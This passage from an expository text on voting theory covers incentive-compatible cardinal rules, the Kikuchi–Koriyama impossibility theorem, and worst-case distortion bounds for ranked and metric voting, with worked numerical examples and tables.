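With only two alternatives, a rule that induces honest reports can make much less use of voters' intensities. As we saw, all supporters of a reform would choose the same lottery from any menu. A Bayesian incentive compatible rule must therefore give the reform the same average chance of passing whichever favourable report a voter makes, and the same is true among unfavourable reports.

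Azrieli and colleagues show that no cardinal rule can beat the best majority threshold if the voters' values are independent and follow the same distribution. Suppose supporters of a reform gain 10 on average and opponents lose 30. The reform then raises expected welfare only if more than three-quarters of the group support it, so the best rule requires that much support.

The proof turns any cardinal rule into an ordinal one by replacing the result at each profile with the average result over all profiles with the same supporters. This doesn't change any voter's average chances, so it doesn't change expected welfare, which depends only on those chances. The new rule is still anonymous because the voters' values follow the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the average can depend on who the supporters are, so the new rule may treat voters unequally.

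A cardinal rule can therefore improve on an ordinal one only if it must be anonymous and the voters differ in advance. Even then, it offers no improvement when there are two voters. Azrieli and colleagues prove that one of two rules is always optimal among anonymous rules: adopting the reform when either voter supports it, or adopting it only when both do.

With three or more voters, some distributions do allow a gain. Suppose voters 1 and 2 each value a reform at 10 or −100 with equal probability, and voter 3 values it at 1 or −1. The best anonymous ordinal rule is unanimity, because if only two voters support the reform, the third is often someone who would lose 100. It yields an expected welfare of

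(1/8) × (10 + 10 + 1) = 2.625.

But it also lets voter 3 block a reform that is worth 19 in total. The following anonymous rule prevents this.

| Reported values, in any order | Unanimity | Cardinal rule |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | adopt | adopt |
| 10, 10, −1 | reject | adopt |
| 1, 1, −100 | reject | adopt |
| −100, −100, −100 | reject | adopt |
| Anything else | reject | reject |

Expected welfare rises to 5. The rule adopts the reform when all three voters report −100, which looks absurd, but this combination never occurs if everybody is honest, and adopting the reform there removes voter 3's reason to exaggerate. By reporting −100 instead of −1, voter 3 blocks the reform when the others both report 10, but causes its adoption when they both report −100. These two cases are equally likely, so the lie doesn't change the reform's average chance of adoption. The line with 1, 1 and −100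 similarly ensures that voters 1 and 2 gain nothing by reporting 1 instead of 10, or 10 instead of 1.

The gain comes from giving more influence to the people with more at stake. The reform's average chance of adoption is 1/4 whatever voter 3 reports. When everybody is honest, the rule adopts the reform exactly when voters 1 and 2 both support it. An organiser who was free to treat voters differently could ignore voter 3 and get the same expected welfare of 5 from an ordinal rule. The cardinal rule achieves the same welfare while remaining formally anonymous, but this may not satisfy a group that chose anonymity because it wanted equal influence.

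For simplicity, the example gives some values a probability of zero. Azrieli and colleagues prove that a similar rule works if every voter has a small chance of each value. The rule is still sensitive to the probabilities, which the organiser and all the voters must know.

When voters and alternatives are symmetric in advance, majority rule is the best Bayesian incentive compatible rule if voters' values are independent, but another rule can sometimes beat it if those values are correlated. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) cites this 2012 result by Patrick Schmitz and Thomas Tröger.

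### Why some loss remains

No incentive-compatible rule can recover all the welfare that rankings lose, except a dictatorship that is optimal for the chosen weights. Kikuchi and Koriyama call a rule ex ante Pareto efficient if no other rule, ordinal or cardinal, raises one voter's expected utility without lowering another's. They prove that a rule is both efficient in this sense and Bayesian incentive compatible exactly when it is a dictatorship. The theorem holds for two or more voters and two or more alternatives. Voters' utilities may be correlated, but every combination of utilities between 0 and 1 must be possible.

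An efficient rule must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Unless one voter has all the weight, some voter has a positive weight of at most one-half. This voter can gain by raising their favourite's score to 1 and lowering their last choice's score to 0. Neither change can hurt them, and with a weight this small there is always some chance that exaggerating this way changes the result.

Kim's scale fixes the value of each voter's favourite at 1 and last choice at 0, but voters can still misreport the value of their second choice. Suppose the rule in the two-voter example elected the alternative with the highest reported total. If one voter is honest, the other does best to report 1 for their second choice when its true value is above 3/4, and 0 when it is below.

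The theorem is compatible with Kim's results, because Kim's efficient rules only have to be better than other ordinal rules. It also doesn't measure how much welfare is lost to ensure honest voting. In the two-voter example, Kim's rule loses less than 1 per cent of the highest possible total welfare.

A group that votes on many separate issues may be able to reduce the loss further. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a 2007 result by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein, who link the decisions and require each voter's reports to match the expected distribution of values. If a voter is expected to feel strongly about a tenth of the issues, they may report strong feelings on only a tenth. Exaggerating on one issue then leaves them with fewer strong reports for issues they may care about more. With enough independent issues, the results come close to those of any given efficient rule.

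### Distortion

An ordinal rule's distortion measures how much welfare it can lose by using only rankings. This is the worst-case ratio from the previous section, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006. We divide the highest total utility of any alternative by the expected total utility of the rule's choice, then take the worst case over all rankings and all utilities that fit them. A distortion of 1 means that no welfare is lost. Unlike the results above, this assumes that voters rank the alternatives honestly.

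The worst-case welfare loss is unlimited if utilities can be any non-negative numbers. If one voter prefers a and another prefers b, either might care a million times more than the other. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) concludes that rankings give little information about total welfare unless utilities are restricted in some way. Most studies therefore assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1.

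Suppose two voters disagree about alternatives a and b, and the rule elects a. Voter 1, who prefers a, may value both at about 1/2, while voter 2 may value b at 1 and a at 0.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The distortion is 1.5/0.5 = 3. Electing b could be just as bad, because the voters' roles could be reversed. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected total of 1, which reduces the distortion to 1.5.

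The answer changes if we give every voter's favourite the value 1 and last choice the value 0. *Truthful approximations to range voting* notes that with two alternatives, majority rule then always achieves the highest total, so its distortion is 1. But this is because the scale gives every voter's preference the same strength, so the homeowner who loses 100 from the renovation counts the same as one who gains 10. A low distortion on this scale therefore doesn't show that majority rule protects people with strong preferences.

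### What the worst case looks like

*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each voter's utilities add up to 1, we can find the worst case by checking only profiles in which each voter divides their utility equally among their top r alternatives and values the rest at 0, where r can differ between voters. Any utilities that fit a ranking are a weighted average of such patterns. For example, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is an average of (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The worst-case calculation is linear in each voter's utilities, so one of the patterns is always at least as bad as the average.

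We can apply this to our three-voter election, where the rankings are abc, abc and bac.

| Choice | Worst-case utilities | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| a | Voters 1 and 2 indifferent; voter 3 values only b | 2.5 |
| b | Voters 1 and 2 value only a; voter 3 indifferent | 7 |
| a with probability 10/17, b with probability 7/17 | Either of the above | about 1.55 |

The lottery in the last row has the lowest distortion of any choice for these rankings. The actual loss from electing a is much smaller than the worst case. If we rescale each voter's original scores to add up to 1, the totals are about 1.33 for a and 1.49 for b, a ratio of 1.13.

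For a given set of rankings, Ebadian and colleagues find the best lottery by solving a linear program. The number of variables is proportional to the number of voters times the number of alternatives, so their method is much faster than earlier ones.

### More alternatives

Worst-case distortion grows quickly with the number of alternatives. Suppose 90 voters form nine groups of ten. Each group has its own favourite, and everybody ranks a tenth alternative, z, second.

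- If the rule elects z, voters may value only their favourites, so that z has a total of 0.
- If it elects one group's favourite, that group may be indifferent between all ten alternatives, giving the winner a total of 1. The other 80 voters may value z almost as much as their own favourites, at about 1/2 each. The total for z is then 41.

With m alternatives, the same construction shows that every rule without lotteries has a distortion of order m² or more. Plurality achieves this order when there are many voters. Its winner is the favourite of at least n/m of the n voters, and each voter's favourite is worth at least 1/m to them, so the winner's total is at least n/m². No alternative can have a total above n, so plurality's distortion is at most m².

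Lotteries reduce the distortion to order √m. To see why they can't do better, take 100 alternatives and 1,000 voters in ten groups of 100, where each group has a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these favourites a probability of 10 per cent or less. Suppose the voters in that favourite's group value nothing else, and everybody else is indifferent between the 100 alternatives. The favourite's total welfare is 109, but the lottery's expected total is at most 19.

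| Best rule of each kind | Order of distortion |
|---|---|
| No lotteries | m² |
| Lotteries, strategy-proof and based on rankings | √(m log m) |
| Lotteries based on rankings | √m |

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) credits the bound of order m² to Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues, and the bound of order √m to work by Craig Boutilier, Soroush Ebadian and their colleagues. The last two rows differ only slightly, so strategy-proofness adds little to the worst-case loss once a group accepts lotteries.

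These results describe how distortion grows with the number of alternatives and ignore constant factors, so they are a poor guide to elections with few alternatives. Ebadian and colleagues calculate the exact distortion, for up to five alternatives, of lotteries that choose alternatives in proportion to their scores. These values are much lower than you would expect from the general bounds, and they lead to different recommendations about which rule to use.

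Comparing rules by their worst case can also give odd results. The Borda count elects z in the example with 90 voters, so its distortion has no upper limit, while plurality's distortion has the best possible order even though plurality ignores most of each ranking. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) instead assumes that rankings reflect utilities with some random error. A voter who values two alternatives almost equally is then about as likely to rank them one way as the other, so a large majority for one of them is evidence of a real difference in utility. In this model, rules that use only first choices do worse than Borda and Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative that wins the most two-way votes.

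### Distances instead of utilities

The bounds are much lower if voters and alternatives are points in a space and a voter's welfare loss is their distance from the winner. The space can have any number of dimensions, or be more abstract, as long as the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Voters rank alternatives from nearest to furthest, but the rule doesn't know the distances. Metric distortion is the voters' total distance from the rule's choice divided by their lowest total distance from any alternative, in the worst case.

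Suppose again that voter 1 prefers a, voter 2 prefers b, and the rule elects a. Voter 1 may be halfway between a and b, while voter 2 is at b.

| | Distance to a | Distance to b |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 1 |

The worst-case ratio is 3, and a coin toss reduces it to 2. A majority vote between two alternatives never gives a ratio above 3. Suppose a wins, and let D be the distance between a and b. Only the voters who prefer b, at most half of the n voters, can be further from a than from b, each by at most D. So the total distance to a exceeds the total distance to b by at most nD/2. The other voters, at least half, are each at least D/2 from b, so the total distance to b is at least nD/4. The excess is therefore at most twice the total distance to b, so the ratio is at most 3.

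With more alternatives, a rule without lotteries can still guarantee a factor of 3. Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved this in 2020, and Fatih Kizilkaya and David Kempe later found a simpler rule called Plurality Veto. Each candidate starts with one point for every first place. The voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those with points left, and the last candidate with points wins.

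Finding the best lottery has been harder.

| Rule | Metric distortion |
|---|---|
| Best rule without lotteries | 3 |
| Random voter's favourite | 3 − 2/n |
| First lottery below 3 by a constant (2024) | 2.753 |
| Two methods published in 2026 | 2.5 |
| Best proven guarantee (September 2026) | 2.1248 |
| Lower limit for every lottery | 2.1126 |

Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) proved the bound of 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. The main ideas in their analysis came from the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

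Their rule builds on a game in which one player draws two candidates independently from a lottery, the other names a third, and a random voter picks a favourite among the three. The first player's equilibrium lottery is called a stable 2-lottery. Drawing a single winner from it gives a distortion of 7/3, even though calculating the lottery requires knowing only how often each candidate is the favourite within a group of three. Cai and colleagues lower the distortion to 2.1248 by adjusting how much a challenger's chance of winning depends on the share of the lottery that a voter likes less than the challenger.

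A lottery over many candidates can be hard to explain to voters. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) proves that a lottery over two candidates, with suitable probabilities, is always enough to achieve a distortion below 3. The guaranteed improvement is far too small to matter in practice, but when half the voters have the same favourite, some lottery over two candidates has a distortion of at most 7/3. No rule limited to two candidates can guarantee a distortion below 7/3 in every election.

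Measuring each voter's burden by distance still requires comparing people, because the total treats a kilometre as equally bad for everybody. If one resident can't walk and another enjoys the exercise, the choice that minimises total distance may not minimise total hardship. The low bounds come from assuming this common unit and from the limits that distances place on how much voters' burdens can differ.

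### Adding a little information about intensity

Several recent studies examine how much ranked ballots improve when voters can also give coarse information about intensity. In *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026), voters can mark a large gap between two adjacent alternatives in their ranking. A gap is large if the nearer alternative is at most α times as far from the voter as the other. With α = 1/2, for example, the nearer alternative is at most half as far away.

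The benefit depends on whether voters must mark every large gap. In the example with a ratio of 3, voter 2 is at b, so the gap between b and a is large. If marks are mandatory, voter 2 must mark it, and voter 1, who is halfway between the alternatives, must not mark one. The rule can then elect b. The hard cases are when both voters mark a gap or neither does, and with α = 1/2 the ratio in those cases is at most 2.

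If marks are voluntary, their absence proves nothing. Voter 2 might not bother, so no rule without lotteries can guarantee less than 3.

With more alternatives, the guarantee under mandatory marks depends on how high in the ranking each voter's first mark is. If α = 1/2 and every voter's first mark is between their second and third choices, Abbaszadeh and colleagues' rule has a distortion of at most 2.5. If the first mark is always between the third and fourth choices, the bound is about 2.65.

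Even voluntary marks can be valuable in a particular election. Abbaszadeh and colleagues measure how much higher the distortion can be if a rule ignores the marks on the ballots. With ten alternatives and α = 1/2, the distortion can be at least 2.8 times as high.

If utilities add up to 1, voters can also sort the alternatives using fixed thresholds. With one threshold, a voter might approve everything that accounts for at least a tenth of their total utility. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) shows that, for a committee of any fixed size, the best lottery with t well-chosen thresholds has distortion of order m^(1/(t+1)). One threshold therefore gives order √m, the same as a complete ranking, and two give order m^(1/3). But voters may find it hard to say what share of their total utility comes from an alternative.

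Learning a few exact utilities also reduces distortion. Abbaszadeh and colleagues cite earlier work by Georgios Amanatidis and others on rules without lotteries, where voters give their full rankings and may also be asked for their utilities for selected alternatives. One question per voter reduces the distortion from order m² to order m. Order log m questions reduce it to order √m, and order (log m)² questions keep it below a constant, however many alternatives there are.

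These guarantees assume honest answers, but voters with strict preferences can manipulate any deterministic rule that uses intensities, for example by marking a gap that isn't there.
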